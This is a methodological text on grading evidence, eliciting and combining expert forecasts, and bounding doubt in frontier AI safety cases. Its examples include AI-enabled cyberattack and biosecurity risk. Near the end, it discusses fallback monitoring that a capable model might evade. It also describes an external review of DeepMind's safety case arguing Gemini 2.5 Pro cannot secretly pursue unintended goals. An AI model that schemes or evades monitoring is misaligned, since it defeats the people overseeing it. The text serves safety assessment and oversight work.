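| **0** | Measures nothing | Has no known date | The developer did everything | No |

Suppose a developer is preparing a new model for release in 2027 and makes three estimates. The grades are for the evidence behind each estimate.

| Estimate | Evidence | Directness | Age | Independence | Could have gone against |
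|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model at most doubles a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work | Trial by Hong and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agents break into outside systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 test runs | Review by Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 260 groups will attack next year | Opinion of the developer's staff | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The trial gets 2 for independence. A nonprofit ran it and its funders had no authority over the design, but one funder was an industry body with a seat on the advisory board. The trial's weakest grade is for age, and running it again with a current model would fix that. Until then, the developer shouldn't claim that uplift is at most double, since even the 2025 result is compatible with a larger uplift.

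Anthropic's review found 6 affected runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If the affected runs were independent, the 95% upper bound would be about 1 in 11,900, just inside the limit. The claim would then hold only if the reviewers found at least 84% of the affected runs, so a search that catches 75% wouldn't be good enough. The runs also came in clusters, which makes the bound less certain. An outside team should search a sample of the transcripts again and test the search with planted incidents.

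The estimate of 260 groups gets the top grade for age because the staff made it last month. That grade doesn't make up for the zeros, so the practitioner shouldn't add or average the grades. Two people should grade the evidence separately and discuss any differences, since the grades are judgements too.

The practitioner should then compare the grades with the break-even values. Only 17% more groups would make the cyberattack claim fail, so the estimate of the number of groups most urgently needs more work. The developer can replace part of the staff's opinion with records of groups already active, but it can't count groups that don't exist yet. For those, the WIPP rule would allow expert judgement, though the developer would need a documented elicitation with a mostly external panel instead of a figure from its own staff.

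## Examining how experts were questioned and their answers combined

Suppose the developer in the cyberattack example asks nine outside specialists, rather than its own staff, how many groups will attack. Eight answer 250 and one answers 1,000. The claim fails if the developer uses the average, 333, which is above the break-even value of 303, but holds if it uses the median, 250. A developer that sees these answers before choosing between the average and the median can therefore choose whether its claim holds.

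Structured expert judgement is a documented procedure for obtaining, testing and combining experts' numerical estimates, intended partly to settle such choices in advance. NUREG-1563, guidance the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in 1996 for its work on nuclear waste, sets out a procedure with nine steps, from defining the objective and choosing the experts to combining their answers and documenting the work. The practitioner can review a developer's file in much the same order.

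### Before the experts answer

The file should start with every version of each question, the date of each change and the reason for it. "How many groups will attack next year?" doesn't define a group or an attack, so two experts who expect the same events could give very different answers. Definitions also get lost when answers are quoted. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a "human-caused" disease outbreak in 2028, and their definition covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. A safety case that quoted the answer as the risk of bioterrorism would misreport the result.

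The answer format can affect estimates even more than the question's wording. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader cites a survey of the public in which asking for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably smaller among experts and experienced forecasters, but this was an opinion, not a test result. For a very small probability, the developer could ask half the panel in each format and compare the answers.

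The practitioner needs the names of everyone the developer approached, including those who refused or dropped out, because people who accept may differ from those who decline. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists for SaferAI's panel on cyberattacks and recruited nine, whom they call a convenience sample. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts), according to another comment under the announcement. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing interest in human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

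Knowledge of the subject doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In the laboratory trial, fewer than 7% of the novices in either group completed the core tasks. The median virologist had predicted 30% without AI and 40% with it, while the median superforecaster had predicted 8% and 16%. Parry and colleagues warn that these differences are noisy, since only 17 virologists took part. But knowing how to produce a virus is different from knowing how often beginners succeed, so a panel on AI misuse needs people who know about the misusers.

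All the experts should receive the same dated evidence file, including evidence against the developer's claim. The practitioner can ask an outsider to name the most important sources on the question and see which are missing from the file. The newest capability results matter most, because a panel that hasn't seen them may be forecasting something that has already happened.

The last thing to check is how the experts were trained. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts learn the basics of probability, practise on a toy problem, and disclose their expertise and any vested interests. The file should contain the practice answers and show whether the experts took "best guess" to mean the most likely value or the average. Murray and colleagues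 cite studies finding that people tend to give the most likely value. As the cyberattack calculation showed, multiplying such values can understate expected harm.

### First estimates, discussion and revision

Each expert should answer alone before seeing anyone else's figures. In SHELF, experts usually give a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles. SaferAI based its panel on IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the limits.

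An IDEA analyst therefore has to convert ranges with different confidence levels to a common level. For example, an expert might give a range of 200 to 400 groups with 60% confidence. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, the 90% range is about 105 to 495, so an assumption the expert never made raises the upper limit by almost 100 groups. The practitioner should have both ranges and the conversion rule.

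First estimates also reveal mistakes. One of SaferAI's experts gave a figure for attackers with AI that was three times lower than the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Both might have had reasons, so the file should show whether the facilitator asked for them. Fatigue may also explain such answers, because each expert had to give 50 estimates for the panel's single risk model, with an uncertainty range and a rationale for every one.

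The practitioner checks what the experts argued about in the discussion, what new evidence they introduced, and who led it. A facilitator who works for the developer can influence the result just by choosing which expert with an outlying estimate has to explain it. SaferAI had superforecasters run its online workshop.

The experts then revise their estimates in private. The file should keep both rounds of estimates, with a reason for each large change. A narrower range may be justified if the estimates converge after someone presents a new experiment. If there was no new evidence, the experts may have just moved towards the middle, and a narrow range in the safety case would overstate what they know.

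### What each procedure leaves open to checking

Delphi, one of the oldest of these procedures, usually keeps the experts anonymous and lets them revise their answers over several rounds. SHELF instead brings them together to agree on one probability distribution. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Roger Cooke's classical model combines the experts' answers with a formula that weights each expert by how well they do on seed questions, which are questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know.

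The NRC also uses a system with four levels of effort from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which reported in 1997 on estimating earthquake hazard. At Level 1, a small team evaluates the literature, and at Level 2 it also consults outside specialists. At Level 3, the specialists debate the evidence in workshops, and at Level 4, a facilitator works with a panel of experts who each make their own evaluation. SSHAC separates proponents, who argue for a theory, from evaluators, who must represent the full range of defensible views. That separation would be useful on AI panels because a developer's threat specialist could easily end up doing both.

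| Procedure | What the practitioner can check | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Delphi** | Every round of answers and how far each expert moved | Whether arguments or conformity moved them |
| **IDEA** | Both private rounds and the combination formula | The experts' accuracy, unless the organisers add seed questions |
| **SHELF** | The private estimates and the agreed distribution | How the group got from one to the other |
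| **Cooke's classical model** | The seed answers, scores and weights | Whether skill on the seeds carries over to the real question |
| **SSHAC** | At Levels 3 and 4, the workshops and the comments of reviewers who follow the study throughout | Whether the evaluators' final weights are accurate |
| **NUREG-1563** | Whether the file covers all nine steps | Whether the experts can estimate the quantity at all |

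A developer could combine the procedures by running IDEA, adding Cooke's seed questions, and documenting everything as NUREG-1563 recommends. There is little evidence that any one procedure is generally the most accurate. Williams and colleagues compared SHELF, Cooke's model and equal weighting in one elicitation for a clinical trial. All three beat the individual experts and SHELF did best, but a single medical panel can't establish which is most accurate for AI forecasts.

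### Cooke's calibration score

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formulas. For each of *N* seed questions, an expert states 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which are the values that the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The quantiles create four intervals, into which the true values should fall 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

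Let *p*ₖ be the expected share for interval *k* and *s*ₖ the share that actually fell there. The mismatch is

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ), summed over the four intervals,

where an empty interval adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

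| | True values in each interval | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A** | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| **Expert B** | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For A, *T* is 20 × (2 × 0.1 × ln 2 + 2 × 0.4 × ln 0.889) ≈ 0.89. B was badly overconfident, since B's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten true values but contained only four.

A score based on ten questions is unstable. If one true value had fallen just below A's 5% quantile instead of just above it, the counts would be 2, 3, 4 and 1, and A's score would drop from 0.83 to 0.31. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

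An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If interval *k* takes up a share *r*ₖ of that range, the score is

Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ),

averaged over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one with 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. One colleague with extreme quantiles can stretch the range and change everyone's score, so the practitioner should repeat the calculation without each expert in turn.

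Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If A gave the wider ranges on every question and B the narrower ones, the products would be about 0.19 and 0.002, and A would get 99% of the weight. The analyst can also exclude everyone below a calibration cut-off, choosing the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the same seed questions. The practitioner should ask for the result with and without the cut-off.

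All this assumes that the seed questions are independent. Calleo shows that if the questions share a cause, one surprise can make well-calibrated experts score badly together. In simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, a factor of about 1.6 fewer. Dividing *T* by 1.6 would raise B's calibration score to about 0.025 and B's share of the weight from 1% to 12%.

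The outcomes that AI seed questions ask about often share a cause, as those in the benchmark forecasts discussed earlier did, so adding more questions may help little. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent questions. The developer needs different kinds of seed questions, such as ones about insurance losses, police records and trial results as well as benchmark scores.

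### Whether performance weights work

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the model on 33 professional studies. As expected, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study when tested on the same seed questions used to set the weights. They then set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good.

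Robert Clemen had found weaker evidence for performance weighting in a 2008 comment on Cooke's method. He left out one seed question at a time and predicted its answer using weights from the others. Performance weighting won in nine of 14 studies, but if each study were a coin flip, it would win at least nine 21% of the time. Cooke objected that this test is biased. Removing the question on which an expert did worst makes that expert look better on the remaining ones, so the expert gets extra weight in predicting the removed question. Colson and Cooke's larger test sets reduce this problem.

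The result of 26 out of 33 depends on how they defined winning, which was by multiplying calibration by information, as the model itself does. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had only about 75% of the calibration of the equally weighted ones, but about twice the information. According to Williams and colleagues, Clemen similarly found narrower distributions that were less well calibrated. An engineer who needs a precise estimate may welcome that trade-off, but in a safety case, a narrower range that misses the truth more often could leave out the outcome the board most needs to see.

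Critics also object that the weights depend on the choice of seeds. Calleo tested a related weakness on 45 published studies by assuming that the seeds carried 20% to 50% less information than their number suggests. This moved more than 5% of the weight between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies. Performance weights are still worth calculating because they can expose an expert like B. But the practitioner should compare the performance-weighted result with the equally weighted one and ask for an explanation if only one satisfies the claim.

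### How the combination rule changes the answer

If three experts put the probability of a harm at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their average is 3.7%. Another rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 1.0%. It converts each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. If the safety case has a limit of 2%, the claim that the risk is below it fails with the average but holds with the geometric mean of odds.

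| Estimates | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 1% |

The average is right if one of the three experts has the correct probability and nobody can tell which. Each expert then has a one-in-three chance of being correct, and the ordinary rules of probability give 3.7%. But the average depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. An expert who carelessly writes 20% instead of 10% nearly doubles the average.

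The case for the geometric mean of odds is that it treats new evidence consistently. If a discovery multiplies every expert's odds by five, the combined odds also rise fivefold, whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after updating them. With the average, the order matters. Updating the 3.7% average gives 16%, but updating the three estimates before averaging them gives 14%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää et al., 2014) also reports that a related rule beat the average on geopolitical questions. But most such questions resolve within months and concern less extreme probabilities than a safety case does.

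With this rule, a single very low estimate greatly lowers the result. In the table's last row, one expert is nearly certain that nothing will happen, which cuts the result tenfold. An estimate of exactly zero would make the result zero regardless of the others. Williams and colleagues describe the same problem with multiplying whole distributions instead of single probabilities. If two experts' distributions barely overlap, the combined distribution can also concentrate on values between them that neither expert considers likely.

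Using the median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, whether that answer is careless, dishonest or a well-founded warning. In the table, the median would stay at 1% even if the highest estimate rose to 90%.

For a limit on harm, the average seems the best default, because wrongly dismissing the 10% would be the worse mistake. The practitioner should then examine the reasons behind the highest estimate with particular care. The developer should commit to the rule before the first round and report the other results too.

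The final part of the file records the individual answers, the weights, the software version and every exclusion, so that someone else can redo the combination. Experts may speak more freely if readers can't tell who gave which answer, so the developer can publish the answers under codes and give the practitioner the key.

### SaferAI's experts and their simulated colleagues

SaferAI's nine experts worked on one of its nine cyber risk models, the one for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues gave the experts equal weight. To look for overconfidence, they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. As they point out, this doesn't measure calibration, because the whole group could be wrong. Seed questions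 would at least have let them compare the experts' estimates with known answers.

For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists with different backgrounds, after checking the method against the human panel. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

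These gaps multiply, so if the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each half the human estimates, the total harm would be one eighth as large. In the ransomware model, the human estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt included the information that this model could solve the easier tasks too.

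Nobody knows whether the humans or the simulations were closer to the truth. But one language model played all five simulated experts, so they weren't independent, and their closer agreement may come from shared training rather than better knowledge. One specialist checked the simulated values for implausible figures, but as the earlier test with planted errors showed, a reviewer can judge a false figure to be only slightly high. A developer can use simulated experts to draft questions or look for missing arguments. If the developer uses them for estimates, the practitioner shouldn't count them as panel members.

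### A condition that had already come true

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated this probability under 13 hypothetical scenarios about AI capability.

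The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza. The second figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. A safety case that quoted the 0.3% baseline would therefore be relying on people who mostly thought this capability was years away.

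The experts would not necessarily say 1.5% now. A consistent forecaster's baseline is an average over the futures in which the capability arrives in time and those in which it doesn't. A baseline of 0.3% and a conditional forecast of 1.5% therefore imply at most a 20% chance that it arrives in time, since 20% × 1.5% is already 0.3%. After learning that it had arrived, such a forecaster could move to 1.5%, or could decide that a test passed so early is a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

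The later survey by Parry and colleagues suggests that forecasters didn't raise their estimates all the way to 1.5%. Work on the survey began after o3 had passed the test, and the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the survey asked different people and also counted outbreaks costing at least $1 trillion. Still, it is a reason not to treat "1.5% if the capability arrives" as a reliable prediction of what experts will believe when it does. The developer should ask the panel again, with the new test result in the evidence file.

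The forecasts also varied widely. In the later survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A safety case that reported only the median of 0.3% would leave out how much the experts disagreed.

### The tournament that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. It rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups' forecasts differed most, in percentage points, on AI.

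They also disagreed about nearer dates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) lists the tournament's estimates of the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of the world's population. The experts put it at 1.22% by 2030, and the superforecasters at 0.25%. For 2100, the figures were 10.25% and 4%. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, so inviting a few different people could have noticeably changed their median.

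Months of discussion hardly changed participants' forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed. Strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. Participants also gave more mundane explanations, with one recalling that replies to a forecast often took more than a week and that by then the participant had forgotten the details.

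Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risk. General pessimism or optimism may therefore account for part of an expert's estimate. A developer can check for this by also asking its panel about an unrelated danger.

A follow-up brought together 22 people from the two sides. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical ones at 0.12%. The average is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds about 1.7%, and neither represents what either side believes. When a panel splits like this, the safety case should give both sides' figures and show whether its claim holds under each.

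### Whether short-term accuracy says anything about distant harm

Performance weighting for a rare harm assumes that people who answer short-term seed questions more accurately also forecast the harm more accurately. The tournament allows a partial test of this assumption because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on those 38 questions with their long-term risk estimates.

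The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would have done little to resolve the disagreement. This doesn't show whether short-term accuracy predicts accuracy on the distant questions, because nobody knows the answers to those yet.

The seed questions also did little to distinguish the groups, since superforecasters and experts had nearly the same overall accuracy. Neither group's individual members beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing one group over the other would have, which supports combining many opinions instead of looking for the best expert.

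The results differed on particular subjects. AI achieved gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. But superforecasters were closer on the cost of green hydrogen, which was $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Their median forecast was $4.50, compared with the experts' $3.50. An analyst who used only the AI questions as seeds would therefore have favoured the experts, but using only the hydrogen question would have reversed that preference.

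In another small test, Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 respondents who had best predicted the laboratory trial's results. Their median probability of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, against 0.3% for all respondents. That gap is tiny compared with the 200-fold spread among the forecasters, so even seed questions from the right field did little to settle the estimate of harm.

Cooke's score is also limited for very rare events, because it does not depend on what an expert believes beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles. Suppose two experts give identical quantiles on every question, including a median of $1 million and a 95% quantile of $10 million for the damage from an attack. They will receive the same score and weight whatever the answers to the seed questions are. One expert thinks damage follows a log-normal distribution, which puts the chance of exceeding $1 billion at about 1 in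 2.5 million. The other thinks that above $10 million, the chance of exceeding a given level of damage falls tenfold each time that level rises tenfold, which puts the chance of exceeding $1 billion at 1 in 2,000. Their probabilities for the event that matters most differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and adding more seed questions in this format would not reveal the difference.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) had already warned that forecasting tournaments suit extinction risk poorly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Participants in the follow-up looked for such proxies among questions that would resolve by 2030, seeking those that would change their minds the most. A developer can do the same on a smaller scale by asking its panel what result within a year would make each member double or halve their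 estimate. The answers won't validate the present estimate, but the practitioner can check next time whether any of those results occurred.

The developer should also limit performance weights to quantities that resemble the seed questions. In the cyberattack example, an expert who forecast last year's attack success rates well should get extra weight on next year's rates. But that record is very little evidence of how well the expert can estimate the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. For that chance, the safety case should show the estimates with equal weights, the reasons behind the highest and lowest estimates, and the experts' views on extreme outcomes in their own words.

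## Deciding what the safety case may claim and wording the conclusion

Suppose that after all this work, a developer is 99% confident that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000. If it writes "the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 a year" in its safety case, it leaves out the 1% chance that the forecast is wrong, which may matter far more than the 1 in 10,000 figure.

### What a 1% doubt can hide

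Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how bad the risk could be for someone in this position. Let *y* be the claimed limit on the probability and *x* the doubt, so that the developer's confidence is 1 − *x*. In the worst case, the probability is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and the catastrophe is certain if the claim is false. The overall probability is then

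(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.0001, this comes to 0.0101, or about 1%, which is a hundred times the claimed limit.

Nearly all of that 1% comes from the developer's doubt about its claim. If the developer lowered its claim to 1 in 1 million with the same confidence, the worst case would still be about 1%. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, make the same point about new aircraft and other critical systems. To keep the worst case below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need more than 99.99% confidence, even if it claimed a probability of zero.

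Engineers sometimes reason that high confidence in a strong claim lets them treat a weaker one as certain. They might be 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, and conclude that it surely fails less than once in 1,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues show that this reasoning can be valid, but only with very high confidence in the stronger claim. In this example, the chance of failure on each use could still be about 1% in the worst case, ten times the 1-in-1,000 limit. The engineers would need slightly more than 99.9% confidence in the stronger claim to support that limit.

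The practitioner should report the 1% as risk the safety case hasn't ruled out, not as the risk itself. Hardly anyone thinks a mistake in a safety case makes a catastrophe certain, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini note that carefully prepared safety claims don't usually seem to be very dangerously wrong. But a developer who wants to rely on that to rule out more of the 1% has to argue for it.

Harm measured in dollars is harder to bound, because damage has no natural maximum. If a developer is 99% confident that the expected damage is below $50 million and knows nothing about the other 1%, it cannot give a worst-case figure. If the damage in that 1% were $100 billion, it would add $1 billion to the expected total.

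### Ten claims at 99% each

A safety case usually depends on many claims. For example, the scenarios must cover the main routes to harm, the testers must have drawn out what the model can do, and the experts must have understood the questions. Suppose ten such claims must all be true and the developer is 99% confident in each. The ten 1% doubts could add up to 10%, so the developer's confidence in the whole argument could be as low as 90%. Putting *x* = 10% into the formula gives a worst case of about 10% a year.

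If the ten claims are independent and the developer is 99% confident in each, its confidence that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, barely above the 90% minimum that holds however the claims are related. It reaches 99% only if the doubts overlap completely, so that anything that made one claim false would make them all false. To guarantee 99% confidence in the whole argument, the developer needs 99.9% confidence in each claim.

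In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated the confidence needed in each part of a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven parts, but 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each. They expect developers would find this very hard to achieve, particularly for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

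It would also be hard to check whether a developer's 99.3% confidence is well calibrated. By the rule of three, showing that claims made with this confidence are wrong less than 0.7% of the time would take about 430 such claims with known outcomes and no errors. No developer has a record like that, so a practitioner should treat confidence figures this high as opinions.

### Reducing the doubt

A developer can look for evidence about what would happen if its main claim were wrong. In the formula, this replaces certain catastrophe with a lower probability. If the developer can show that the yearly probability would be at most 1 in 1,000 even then, the worst case becomes

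0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 9,200,

which is close to the original claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend a chain of such fallback claims, each with its own confidence. If the developer were only 90% confident in the 1 in 1,000 and knew nothing beyond that, the worst case would be about 1 in 900.

The fallback evidence has to apply when the main claim is false. Suppose the main claim is that the model can't plan an attack, and the fallback is that monitoring would catch one. Testing the monitoring on a model that can't plan attacks is then of little use, because a model that can plan them might also be able to evade it.

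Operating without accidents also lowers the worst case, but slowly. In an example by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, someone is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. The worst case falls to 1 in 10,000 only after 1,000 uses without an accident. Applied to the developer's claim, the same method lowers the worst case from 1% to about 0.26% after one year without an accident and about 0.045% after ten. The ten-year figure is still more than four times the claimed limit, and it assumes that the model and its attackers stay the same for a decade.

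Another option is to add a second argument for the same conclusion. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and the two are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. Without evidence of independence, however, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, allows only the conservative bound of 10%, so the second argument may add nothing.

Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If there is a 5% chance that testers missed a dangerous ability, which would defeat both arguments, and the arguments are otherwise independent, then both are wrong about 5.3% of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a similar warning about backup components in AI systems. In its example, a system that needs two of three components to work fails 34% of the time if the components are independent, and about 37% with the measured dependence. The practitioner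 can list the tests, staff and assumptions that two arguments share, and give credit only for what they do not share.

The developer can also make a weaker claim. In the early 1990s, the software for shutting down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report that a review of the whole plant found 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the weaker claim for the software, and later testing supported it with high confidence. An AI developer can similarly weaken a claim about its model if another protection offsets the added risk. If none does, the board has to decide whether to accept that risk.

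In the $50 million example, the developer could be only 57% confident, based on the simulated ranges, that the uplift would be below $50 million, but 95% confident that it would be below $220 million. A board might reject the higher limit, but it would be judging a claim that the calculation supports.

Claims about safeguards often need weakening in the same way. *R-BED* gives a hypothetical test with 12 failures in 40 runs without a safeguard and one failure in 80 runs with it. The raw failure rate is 24 times lower with the safeguard, but the results support a reduction of only about 2.4 times, calculated by dividing the lower bound on the rate without the safeguard by the upper bound on the rate with it.

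### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby created Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) explains that a safety case should state both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment.

The method divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. Each claim should generally follow logically from the claims below it. If "the uplift is below $50 million" rests on estimates for four factors, the case also needs a claim that these four factors cover all the damage. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side-claim. It is often the weakest part of the argument because authors take it for granted. A conclusion should be accepted only if nobody can think of new information that would change it.

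The method also separates what somebody measured from what the developer wants to conclude. For example, the measurement might be that attackers succeeded once in 50 trials, and the useful claim that they will succeed 3% of the time. To weigh the evidence, the practitioner asks how much more likely the measurement would be if the useful claim were true than if it were false. One success in 50 trials is only about 1.7 times as likely at a true rate of 3% as at 5%, so the result fits the developer's claim but is only weak evidence for it over a 5% rate.

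A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence may be wrong. In Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the case, and the developer then has to refute it, change the case, or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer. The file for the $50 million claim might include these invented entries:

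| Defeater | What would settle it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The test network had better defences than most victims have | A trial on networks like the victims' | Open |
| The panel hadn't seen the newest capability results | Asking the panel again | Refuted: the estimates barely changed |
| The count of groups leaves out beginners who need AI to attack | Interviews with investigators, then a new estimate | Upheld: the developer raised the estimate |
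| Somebody may publish a way past the safeguards that works for everyone | No test can rule this out before release | Accepted by the board, with an estimate of the added damage |

The practitioner should examine the accepted defeaters most closely. Each needs an estimate of the risk, a reason for accepting it, and the name of whoever accepted it. If these are missing, the developer may have accepted the defeater only because time ran out.

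Since a large case can have hundreds of defeaters, Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much each could reduce confidence, whether it breaks the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. They also recommend that outsiders help look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The practitioner should add a break-even test to this ranking, which puts any defeater that could push a factor past its break-even value at the top of the list, even if resolving it would take a lot of work.

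### An outside review of a published safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It argued that the model would need both great skill at avoiding detection and an understanding of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed it lacked at least one of these.

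The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months, or four person-months in total. They had the published safety case, Google DeepMind's safety framework and the model card. They did not have a description of the whole system, the company's hazard analysis, or details of how staff would use and oversee the model. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

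Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, built its own model of the system, and worked out for itself how harm could occur. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, searched it for defeaters, and criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

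Many of the problems the reviewers found were in the safety case's scope. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It applied to "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the company used the document to decide on deployment or wrote it purely as research.

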